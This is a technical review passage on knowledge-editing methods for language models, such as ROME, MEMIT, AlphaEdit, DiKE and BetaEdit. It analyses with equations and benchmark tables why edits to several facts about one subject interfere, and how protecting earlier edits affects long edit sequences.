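| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 |

In one case, the editors stored three facts about a woman called Caroline, including that she had moved from Sweden. When asked where she had moved from, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge replied that the question contained no specific information, while the model edited with RoSE answered "Sweden". RoSE scored highest of the editors in both models, but its scores were still low. Many of these facts are dates or long phrases, which may be harder to store in a single vector than a city or a name.

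### Keeping the subject's other facts intact

The locality scores for MEMIT-Merge and RoSE do not cover other facts about the edited subject, such as James's birthplace. Two other groups measured damage to such facts and tried to prevent it by changing the value.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, attribute the damage to a shortcut in the value optimisation. The easiest way to make the model complete "James plays for the" with "Lakers" may be a value that produces "Lakers" after any prompt about James. The new object would then depend on the subject but hardly on the relation:

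$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

To look for this shortcut, they made 100 ROME edits in each of GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much the MLP outputs at each token contributed to the answer. After editing, the contribution from the subject's last token had grown far more than that from the relation's last token. This is partly expected, because ROME writes its change at the subject.

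Their repair, Causal Path Alignment (CPA), finds the value in two phases:

1. With the weights fixed, the editor looks for a hidden state at the relation's last token, in a layer after the edited one, that makes the model state the new object.
2. It then looks for a value at the subject's last token that leads the model to compute this hidden state.

In GPT-J, for example, the edit is in layer 6 and the hidden state is in layer 11. ROME then writes the new value with its usual key and $C$. The table shows results for single edits. Relation specificity measures how well the model avoids giving the new object when asked about the subject's other facts. The last two columns give the probability of the correct answer on a separate benchmark, EVOKE, which tests for side effects of editing. All figures are percentages.

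| Model | Efficacy, ROME | Efficacy, CPA | Relation specificity, ROME | Relation specificity, CPA | Correct answer, ROME | Correct answer, CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.7 | 45.7 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-J | 100.0 | 99.6 | 52.8 | 83.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 | 96.2 | 70.7 | 92.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 56.9 | 84.5 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

CPA raised relation specificity by 21 to 31 points. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it also raised relation specificity by 18 to 27 points in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered efficacy by up to 8 points.

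CPA changes the direction of the edit, and perhaps its size, but leaves the keys as they were, so these gains can't come from less overlap between keys. Any other fact with the same key still receives the whole change. The shared key exposes James's other facts to the edit, and the value determines how many of them break. CPA's lower efficacy suggests that its values may also be somewhat weaker, which could account for part of the gain. Comparing ROME and CPA values that give the new object the same probability would separate the effect of direction from the effect of strength.

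Relation specificity also misses one kind of damage. It measures whether the new object displaces the original, but Takahashi and colleagues found that an edited model often gives a third answer that is neither. The EVOKE results suggest this may be happening here. CPA cut the benchmark's measure of disrupted answers from 17–53% to 1–8%, but the probability of the correct answer hardly changed, and it fell slightly in two models. These questions may be hard for the unedited models too, so the low probabilities may not all reflect damage.

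An older editor called RETS, which the paper uses for comparison, changes the key instead. It writes the edit at the relation's last token, so James's team and citizenship no longer share a key, but "plays for" may now produce similar keys for different players. The equations predict that the damage will shift from the subject's other facts to other subjects. This happened in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In GPT-J, relation specificity rose from 52.8% under ROME to 81.5%, while subject specificity, the corresponding score for other subjects, fell from 79.3% to 61.4%. It did not happen in the two Qwen models, where both scores fell in the 7B model and rose in the 14B one. RETS also adds constraints to protect other subjects, so its results reflect more than the change in position.

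The ablation of CPA shows the same trade-off more sharply. When CPA used only its first phase, which changes the hidden state at the relation, relation specificity stayed high but subject specificity dropped to between 20% and 35%.

### Separating one fact from the rest of the subject

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that one hidden state at the subject holds many attributes. Its editor, DiKE, uses a small trained network to split this state into two vectors, one for the fact to be edited and one for everything else about the subject.

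The network takes the hidden states of the subject and the relation as input. During training, the model must be able to produce the chosen fact from the first vector alone, and other facts about the same subject from the second. A further layer must be able to rebuild the original state from the two vectors. The researchers trained the network once for each model, using 4,722 facts about 1,784 subjects.

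To edit a fact, DiKE changes only the first vector and rebuilds the subject's state from both. The update rule also penalises any change to the second vector. The solution is MEMIT's update multiplied by another matrix:

$$\Delta W_{\text{DiKE}} = \left(W_3^\top W_3 + I\right)^{-1}\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

$W_3$ is the part of the network that computes the second vector from the subject's state. The extra factor shrinks the change in directions that strongly affect this vector, but not in other directions.

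Because this factor is on the left, it acts on outputs, not keys. It leaves the interference coefficient unchanged and reshapes the change in the same way for every key that the edit reaches. DiKE is therefore another repair to the value side.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a new benchmark, FINE-KED, which pairs each of 3,085 edits with an unedited fact about the same subject. The table shows the percentage of these unedited facts that the models answered correctly. The "with constraints" column gives results for a version of MEMIT that also fits the value to three other facts about the subject.

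| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT with constraints | AlphaEdit | DiKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-J | 87.6 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.9 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 70.6 |

DiKE avoided between a third and a half of the damage MEMIT caused, and 97% to 99% of its edits still succeeded. Even so, single DiKE edits to GPT-J lowered its accuracy on the subject's other facts by 16 points. After an edit that made Amsterdam the head of government of Oman, a Llama-3 model edited with ROME also gave Amsterdam as Oman's capital, while one edited with DiKE correctly answered Muscat.

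The constrained version of MEMIT achieved about half of DiKE's gain in GPT-J and Llama-3, but almost none in GPT-2 XL. It needs only a few true facts about the subject, not a trained network. MEMIT-Merge could also include such facts in its joint value, which might protect James's birthplace while the editor changes his team and citizenship.

The network seems to generalize beyond its training data. When neither the subject nor the relation appeared in that data, DiKE still preserved more facts than MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although its lead over AlphaEdit was sometimes small (72.2% against 69.3% for the most similar relations).

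FINE-KED also tests whether edits do more damage when relations are similar, as Takahashi and colleagues found in their small models. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity between each edited relation and its unedited partner. In Llama-3, accuracy after ROME edits was 56.8% for the least similar relations and 47.8% for the most similar. Accuracy after MEMIT edits showed no such trend, at 64.6% for the least similar, 54.9% in the middle and 62.6% for the most similar. Similarity between relations does not reliably predict damage in larger models.

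A further test used batches of one, two, four or eight edits to facts about one subject. DiKE's efficacy stayed close to 100% in most cases and it preserved more unedited facts than the other editors, while ROME got much worse as the batches grew. This doesn't establish that DiKE solves key collision, because FINE-KED's prompts put the relation first, as in "The name of the father of Mitch McConnell is", so the keys for different relations are not identical.

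Edits should still interfere under DiKE when prompts start with the subject's name. Its extra factor doesn't change the weights used to mix a batch's residuals, so ten edits with the same key would each get about a tenth of their intended change before the factor applies. The relation-first prompts may also make the damage in the table look smaller than it would be with identical keys.

Fine-tuning and MEND, which don't use closed-form keys, also damaged the edited subject's other facts. In Llama-3, they left 62.8% and 65.2% of those facts correct, about as many as MEMIT and AlphaEdit did. Key collision therefore can't be the only source of this damage. But fine-tuning and MEND also did far more harm to other subjects than MEMIT did, so much of their damage was probably not specific to the edited subject.

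### Repairs aimed at overlap between subjects

Two other editing methods remove components that many facts share. Neither paper tests edits to several facts about one subject, but both are relevant to why edits to different subjects sometimes interfere.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions in which these keys are largest. Their editor, SUIT, removes the directions that account for 40% of the total squared length from each key before computing the update. If $U$ contains these directions as its columns, the new key is

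$$k' = k - UU^\top k$$

SUIT also restricts the value. It looks for two unit vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and swaps the components of the hidden state $h$ along them, so that one direction favours the new object and the other no longer favours the old one. The formula in the paper simplifies to

$$\delta = (h^\top w_2 - h^\top w_1)(w_1 - w_2)$$

so each edit moves the hidden state along a single line. If the two vectors are at right angles, this is a reflection, which leaves the length of the hidden state unchanged.

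Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit's update rule to write 1,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in ten batches. The table shows how often the model's top answer was right when they changed only the key, only the value, or both.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| New key only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| New value only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
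| Both (SUIT) | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

The new key alone accounts for all of the improvement on neighbouring facts, which are about other subjects. In the first edited layer, the directions that SUIT removes carried 81% of the squared change that reached these facts under AlphaEdit, 68% under MEMIT and 2% under SUIT.

This is strong evidence that the keys of different subjects overlap enough to matter once there are many edits. It also counts against the claim that subjects are naturally orthogonal and need no protection. Even AlphaEdit's projection left too much of the shared component in place.

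However, SUIT's key can't help with James's team and citizenship, because the two edits have identical keys, and removing the same directions from both leaves them identical. The restricted value might do less harm to the subject's other facts, but the benchmarks don't test those facts.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, suggest that facts that share a relation and sentence pattern interfere even when their subjects differ. They used MEMIT to edit batches of 100 facts into Llama-3-8B. MEMIT stored 86% of a varied set of facts, but only 71% of a French set about the capitals of countries, 64% of a Chinese one and 56% of a mixture of the two. There are other possible explanations for this gap. Capitals are well known, so they may be harder to overwrite. The sentences about capitals also put the relation first, which may have made the keys more alike than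 usual.

The editor ORE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds small trained modules at four layers. It defines the desired change as the difference between the hidden states for a sentence with the new answer and one with the model's current answer. It then removes the part of this difference that lies in four directions common to 2,000 other sentences of the same kind. On the sentences about capitals, ORE stored 92% of the facts.

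Most of ORE's success probably comes from its trained modules rather than from removing the shared directions. After 1,000 edits to zsRE facts, dropping the loss term that enforces the removal lowered efficacy from 95.5% to 93.3% and the paraphrase score from 92.2% to 88.8%. That efficacy is still well above MEMIT's, which was about 87% on the same benchmark after 2,000 edits. ORE was slightly worse than MEMIT at preserving unrelated zsRE facts, scoring 29.9% against 32.1% after 2,000 edits.

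ORE trains its modules to act only on the subject's tokens. When the subject comes first, a module receives the same input for James's team and his citizenship, so it must return the same output for both. But ORE trains on all the edits together, so training can search for an output that works for both facts, much as MEMIT-Merge does with its joint value.

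## Long edit sequences and the protection of earlier edits

Most of the repairs described so far write a subject's facts together. Real updates arrive at different times. James may change teams this year and citizenship the next, with thousands of edits about other people in between. Editors built for long sequences therefore protect earlier edits. This works well when each edit concerns a different subject, but it can prevent a new edit from succeeding when its subject has been edited before.

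Protecting earlier edits helps a lot when the edits are about different subjects. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues edited CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B one at a time, at the subject's last token. After 300 edits, 79.7% succeeded without protection and 96.8% with a term that protects earlier edits. After 2,000 edits, the success rates were 0% and 95.6%.

### AlphaEdit's two safeguards

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects pretrained knowledge and earlier edits by different means. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), who reran the method in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the quantity it minimises as

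$$\|(W+\Delta P)K - V\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

$K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The matrix $P$ projects onto directions in which ordinary keys have almost no variance, which protects pretrained knowledge. The second term penalises any change to the outputs for earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. The solution is

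$$\Delta P = R\,K^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

where $R = V - WK$ holds the residuals.

The projection cannot separate James's team from his citizenship, because the two facts have identical keys and it maps identical keys to identical vectors. The history term then weakens the later edit. The $t$-th edit to one key writes a share $b/(1+tb)$ of the residual, where $b = k^\top Pk/\lambda$. MEMIT with a history term suppresses later edits in the same way, with $a$ in place of $b$.

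In theory, the projection leaves pretrained knowledge untouched however many edits follow. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and confirmed AlphaEdit's published success rates, for example 99.3% efficacy on Llama-3-8B. But accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% before editing to 69.0% in Llama-3-8B, and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J. This fits *BetaEdit*'s finding that ordinary keys have some component in every direction, so no projection of this kind can protect them completely.

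### Orthogonal keys and orthogonal outputs

KDE and O-Edit both keep new edits orthogonal to earlier ones, but KDE applies this constraint to the keys and O-Edit applies it to the outputs. As a result, they behave very differently when a later edit concerns a subject that has already been edited.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe KDE in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*. It leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a copy of one layer's $W$, along with a switch that sends questions about edited facts to the copy. After each edit, KDE runs the prompt through the model, collects the vectors that enter this matrix, and stores their main directions as the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes these directions from the gradient $G$ of every later edit:

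$$G \leftarrow G - GUU^\top$$

If an old input $x$ lies in the stored directions, the update satisfies $\Delta W x = 0$, so the copy's output for $x$ stays the same. After 1,000 edits with KDE, LLaMA-2-7B answered 95% of edited zsRE questions correctly, compared with 75% without the projection.

Over these 1,000 edits, KDE stored an average of nine directions per edit, which used about 9,000 of the 11,008 available dimensions. Later edits must fit into the remaining 2,000 or so, even if every subject is new. This may be one reason success fell to 81% after 5,000 edits.

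*O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) instead aims to make the columns of each new update orthogonal to those of earlier updates. Since a single ROME or MEMIT update is the new residual times a row vector, the new residual $r_2$ must be orthogonal to the old one, $r_1$. O-Edit encourages this with a penalty while it optimises the value. A stricter version, O-Edit+, computes the update as usual and then removes the part that overlaps with earlier updates. Both versions also steer updates away from the main directions of the model's gradients on Wikipedia text.

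Cai and Cao write that O-Edit's orthogonality constraint keeps the network's output for earlier facts unchanged. That would be true if the edits' keys were orthogonal, but it doesn't follow from orthogonal residuals. If both edits concern James, the second still moves his output by the usual share of $r_2$. The constraint only ensures that this movement doesn't cancel the first edit's change, which lies along $r_1$. O-Edit can therefore write a second fact about James, but the first survives only if a shift orthogonal to $r_1$ doesn't disrupt it. The constraint may add little protection for facts about one subject, since their value gradients are already nearly orthogonal, though their residuals aren't necessarily.

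The constraint is more useful against weak interference from many different subjects. If 1,500 edits each add the same small fraction of their residual to the output for an unrelated key, the total disturbance is 1,500 times that of one edit when the residuals all point the same way, but only about 39 times when they are at right angles to each other. Cai and Cao made 1,500 CounterFact edits to Mistral-7B, and 61% succeeded with O-Edit+, compared with 19% with MEMIT.

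O-Edit+ also changes the weights less than MEMIT does, which could have explained the gain. To check, Cai and Cao shrank MEMIT's total change to about the same size in four other ways:

- by optimising each value for fewer steps
- by setting random entries of the update to zero
- by removing randomly chosen directions
- by multiplying every update by a constant

None of these runs had a success rate above 22%. The direction of the updates therefore matters, not just their size.

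O-Edit+ also has a drawback for edits to different subjects. If two players move to the Lakers, their edits probably need similar output changes, and O-Edit+ would remove the common part from the second edit. Each edit also uses up at least one output direction. Each output of Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so O-Edit+ could write at most 4,096 edits into one matrix, and fewer after reserving directions for pretrained knowledge.

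### When the same key returns

As the update equations showed, strict protection of James's key leaves no room for a second edit about him. In KDE, this shows up directly in the gradient. For a single token, the gradient is $gk^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient for the layer's output, and if $k$ lies in the stored directions,

$$gk^\top - gk^\top UU^\top = 0$$

KDE can avoid this problem because it trains on the whole prompt, not only at the subject's last token. The projection removes the part of the gradient at "James", but the words "is a citizen of" have their own inputs, and KDE can write the new fact there. Those inputs may resemble the ones from other people's citizenship edits. KDE also stores only enough directions to pass a threshold, so the projection may leave a little of the gradient at "James".

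Xu and colleagues illustrate interference with an example in which protection goes too far. The first edit makes the model answer "Swan River" when asked which body of water is by Smith Mountain Dam. The next edit is meant to make it answer "Smith River" when asked by which body of water the dam is located. With other editors, the model then answers the first question with "Smithan River", a blend of the two. With KDE it answers "Swan River", which Xu and colleagues count as a success. But the two questions mean the same thing, so a user would presumably want the later answer to replace the earlier one.

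The same difficulty arises whenever a fact changes twice. If James moves to the Lakers and then to another team, the protection still applies to the Lakers edit after it is out of date. An editor could avoid this by removing the old key's protection when it receives a newer version of the fact, but it would have to detect that the two requests concern the same fact.

BetaEdit, the editor proposed in the paper of that name, moves from soft to nearly strict protection during a run. It keeps a matrix $S$ that adds up $kk^\top$ for all past edits on top of the weighted covariance of ordinary keys. Every 1,000 edits, it rebuilds the projection $P$ from the directions in which $S$ has eigenvalues below 0.02. Suppose $S$ already includes James's key $k$, and let $w$ be the unit vector along $Pk$. Then

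$$\|Pk\|^2 = (w^\top k)^2 \le w^\top S w < 0.02$$

The update rule writes at most $\|Pk\|^2/\lambda_2$ of the residual for this key. With the paper's setting of $\lambda_2 = 10$, that is less than 0.2%. If the edit to James's citizenship comes shortly after the edit to his team, only the usual history term constrains it. But if BetaEdit rebuilds its projection between the two edits, it can write almost none of the second edit to the first edited layer. It may write somewhat more to the later layers, where intervening edits have changed his key.

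When two keys are similar but not identical, projection removes only part of the second key. For relation-first prompts, Dong and colleagues report a distance of 10.5 between John Smith's keys and about 26 between different people's. If all keys have the same length and those of different people are orthogonal, these distances imply a cosine of 0.84 between two of his keys. Projecting one out of the other then leaves 30% of its squared length. An editor could still write the second fact in full, but the smallest weight change needed is 1.8 times as large as without the projection.

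### BetaEdit's theorem and edits at the last token

*BetaEdit* also contains a theorem on why protecting old edits helps to preserve a model's general abilities. It states that the total change to the weights is smaller with a history term than without one. The proof assumes that the edits don't conflict, meaning that no two updates have a negative inner product:

$$\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle \ge 0$$

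According to the paper, this assumption can fail badly when several edits are about one subject, or when edits are placed somewhere other than the subject's last token.

When two edits share a key, their updates are multiples of $r_i k^\top C^{-1}$ and $r_j k^\top C^{-1}$, so the condition depends only on the residuals. The inner product of the updates has the same sign as $r_i^\top r_j$. If the editor computed the target for James's citizenship on the original model, the second residual partly undoes the first edit, which usually makes the inner product negative. If it computed the target on the edited model, the residuals may well be orthogonal, and the assumption can hold.

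Even then, the theorem is little reassurance, because it concerns the size of the weight change, not whether the edits survive. In a simple example, ten edits share one key, their residuals are equal in length and at right angles to each other, and any one edit made alone would reach 90% of its target. Without protection, the output ends up 2.85 residual lengths from where it started. With a history term, it ends up only 1.15 away, mostly because the later edits were hardly written.

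Placing edits at the prompt's last token gives many edits similar keys even though their subjects differ. As reported earlier, this lowered success sharply when earlier edits were not protected. *BetaEdit* also reports results with the history term. The table shows success after 300 sequential CounterFact edits.

| Model | Last token, unprotected | Last token, protected | Subject token, protected |
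|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% | 50.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | 38.7% | 65.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.3% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Protection roughly doubled success at the last token but left it far below the level at the subject token. After 2,000 edits, success at the last token was zero in all three models, with or without protection.

This supports the key-collision account in one respect. A history term can separate edits only as far as their keys differ, so we expect it to help less when the keys are similar.

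But the keys can't be identical. If all 300 edits had exactly the same key, a history term would let the average edit write only about 2% of its residual, and a success rate of 54.7% would be hard to explain. The last token can attend to the whole prompt, so its key should contain information about both the subject and the relation.

Two other things could explain part of the drop. Edits at the last token may be weaker from the start, as they were for ROME in *Everything is Editable*, and *BetaEdit* doesn't report how well a single edit works there. Edits at the last token also did more general damage to the model. After 300 protected edits, Llama-3-8B scored 49.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the edits were at the last token and 60.1% when they were at the subject. Some of the failures may come from this damage rather than from collisions.

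Recording whether each edit succeeds, by its position in the sequence, would help separate these explanations. If a history term suppresses edits with similar keys, early edits should survive and late ones should fail immediately. If edits at the last token are weak, the first edit should fail about as often as the hundredth.

### Sequential editing that matches a batch

In November 2026, the group behind BetaEdit proposed a way to make sequential edits give the same result as one large batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* keeps two running sums over all edits so far:

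$$A_t = \lambda C + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^\top, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_ik_i^\top$$

Each residual $r_i$ is the gap between the target and the original model's output. The new matrix is always $W_0 + B_tA_t^{-1}$, which is MEMIT's solution for a batch of $t$ edits.

The ordinary history term also uses $A_t$, but it adds each new update to the previous matrix and never revises earlier updates. The batch-equivalent rule instead reweights all the edits whenever a new one arrives. Rounding errors reduced success in Qwen3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits from 91.3% to 81.2% when the researchers updated the matrices recursively instead of recomputing them from the sums.

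The paper derives upper limits on how large the edited matrix can become. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits without protection, grows logarithmically with a history term, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent rule. These limits assume that keys and residuals have bounded length and that the edited keys eventually cover all directions of key space.

The second assumption doesn't hold for a single subject, whose edits all share one key. It also doesn't strictly hold in the main experiments on Llama-3-8B, where 10,000 edited keys can't span a space of 14,336 dimensions. The three growth rates still appear with a single repeated key, and the paper uses that case to show that its limits can't be tightened. In its example, the weight is a single number, the key is always 1, and the residual is the same at every step.

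The table extends the example to residuals in different directions to show what this stability means for facts about James. It lists how far the output for one key moves after 100 edits, in multiples of one residual's length. A single edit would move it by 0.5.

| Rule | All residuals in the same direction | All residuals at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | 5.0 |
| History term | 4.2 | 0.80 |
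| Batch-equivalent | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If 100 facts about James need changes at right angles to one another, the batch-equivalent rule gives each fact only 1/101 of its residual, so the output for James barely changes and the weights stay very close to their original values. A small, stable weight change is therefore a good sign when the edits are about different subjects, but when they are about the same subject it can mean that the editor has stored almost nothing.

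An editor that matches the batch solution therefore also averages edits that share a key. If it received Dong and colleagues' John Smith facts one by one, with fixed keys and targets, it should do as badly as MEMIT did with all 100 in one batch.

The published experiments don't test this. Liu and colleagues used CounterFact and zsRE, and they leave edits to different relations of the same subject for future work. The method does very well on those datasets. In Qwen3-8B, success on CounterFact fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The weights changed more than the theory might suggest, with the norm of the first edited layer's matrix rising from 170 to 212 between those two points.

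The editor can also compute each target on the current model instead of the original one. This loses the guarantee of batch equivalence, but it improved results in tests with MEMIT's scheme for spreading edits over layers. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Qwen3-8B, success was 98.3% with current targets, 88.8% with targets from the original model, and 91.3% for a true batch. For a repeated subject, a current target would include the earlier edits. If the editor still measures the residual from the original output, the averaging would stop, but the newer fact would be written as weakly as it is under an ordinary history term.

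The running sums could allow a better repair for repeated subjects. When a new fact about James arrives, an editor could subtract his old terms from $A_t$ and $B_t$, optimise one joint value for all his edited facts, as MEMIT-Merge does, and add a single new term. This would give the same matrix as a batch edit that used the joint value. The editor would have to keep the text of earlier requests as well as the sums, and repeat the optimisation for each new request about James. A joint value also works less well for very many facts. But this method would avoid both the averaging and the suppression of later edits, and it could remove outdated facts.

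### Same-subject interference and general collapse

An edit to James's team can also disappear because the whole model has broken down. AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits delays this breakdown, but only up to a point. Suresh and Hariharan extended its runs to 10,000 edits and checked the models after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original work, but declined after around 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models worse at general language tasks and changed when they refused unsafe requests.

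In *BetaEdit*'s tests, AlphaEdit broke down sooner in some models, perhaps because it made one edit at a time instead of 100. After 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B no longer gave any of the edited answers, even when AlphaEdit included a history term, while GPT-J still gave 95.9% of them. The BetaEdit method had success rates of 73% to 86% in the three models after 10,000 edits.

Shared subjects can't be the main cause of these breakdowns. At most 1,528 of CounterFact's records, or 7%, repeat a subject. Even if all of those edits failed, success in a 5,000-edit run would not fall to zero. More likely, small disturbances from edits to many subjects accumulate, and the size of the weight change partly reflects this accumulation.

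The two problems also affect the scores differently. The table compares MEMIT's batch of edits about John Smith with AlphaEdit's sequential edits to mostly different subjects.

| Run | Edited facts given correctly | Other subjects' facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 facts about John Smith | 27% | At least 98% preserved |
| GPT-J, 5,000 CounterFact edits | 95.9% | 6.9% answered correctly, down from 13.7% after 300 edits |
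| Llama-3-8B, 5,000 CounterFact edits | 0% | 0% answered correctly, down from 19.4% after 300 edits |

(The CounterFact percentages for other subjects are low from the start because *BetaEdit* counts only the model's top answer.)

When edits share a subject, they fail, but the model keeps its knowledge of other subjects. In GPT-J, by contrast, most edits still work after 5,000 edits, but the model has lost about half of the neighbouring facts it could recall after 300. In Llama-3-8B, the edits and the model's other abilities fail together. High edit success is therefore no evidence that the model is undamaged, and low edit success indicates same-subject interference only if unrelated abilities remain intact.

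Performance can also decline over short edit sequences. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues tested their editor RoSE on sequences of 5 to 40 edits. In Llama, its overall score fell from 67.3 after 20 edits to 59.2 after 40. Protected editors usually collapse on CounterFact only after many more edits, so this drop needs a different explanation.

RoSE's joint values should prevent collisions among facts about one subject when it edits them together. But RoSE omits $C$, so overlap between subjects could explain some of the drop. By the earlier estimate for editing without $C$, 40 edits to other subjects would move an unrelated output in Llama-3.1-8B by at least 0.70 of a residual's length, compared with about 0.05 under ideal whitening. An overall score can't show whether the model lost old edits, lost other facts or failed to store new edits.

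Running RoSE over the same sequence with $C$ restored would show how much of the drop comes from the missing matrix. To measure same-subject interference in a long run, researchers could reuse Duan and colleagues' design, which compares sequences where the first and last edits share a subject and sequences where they don't. Both edits should come within the first few hundred, because a collapsed model fails whether or not the edits share a subject.
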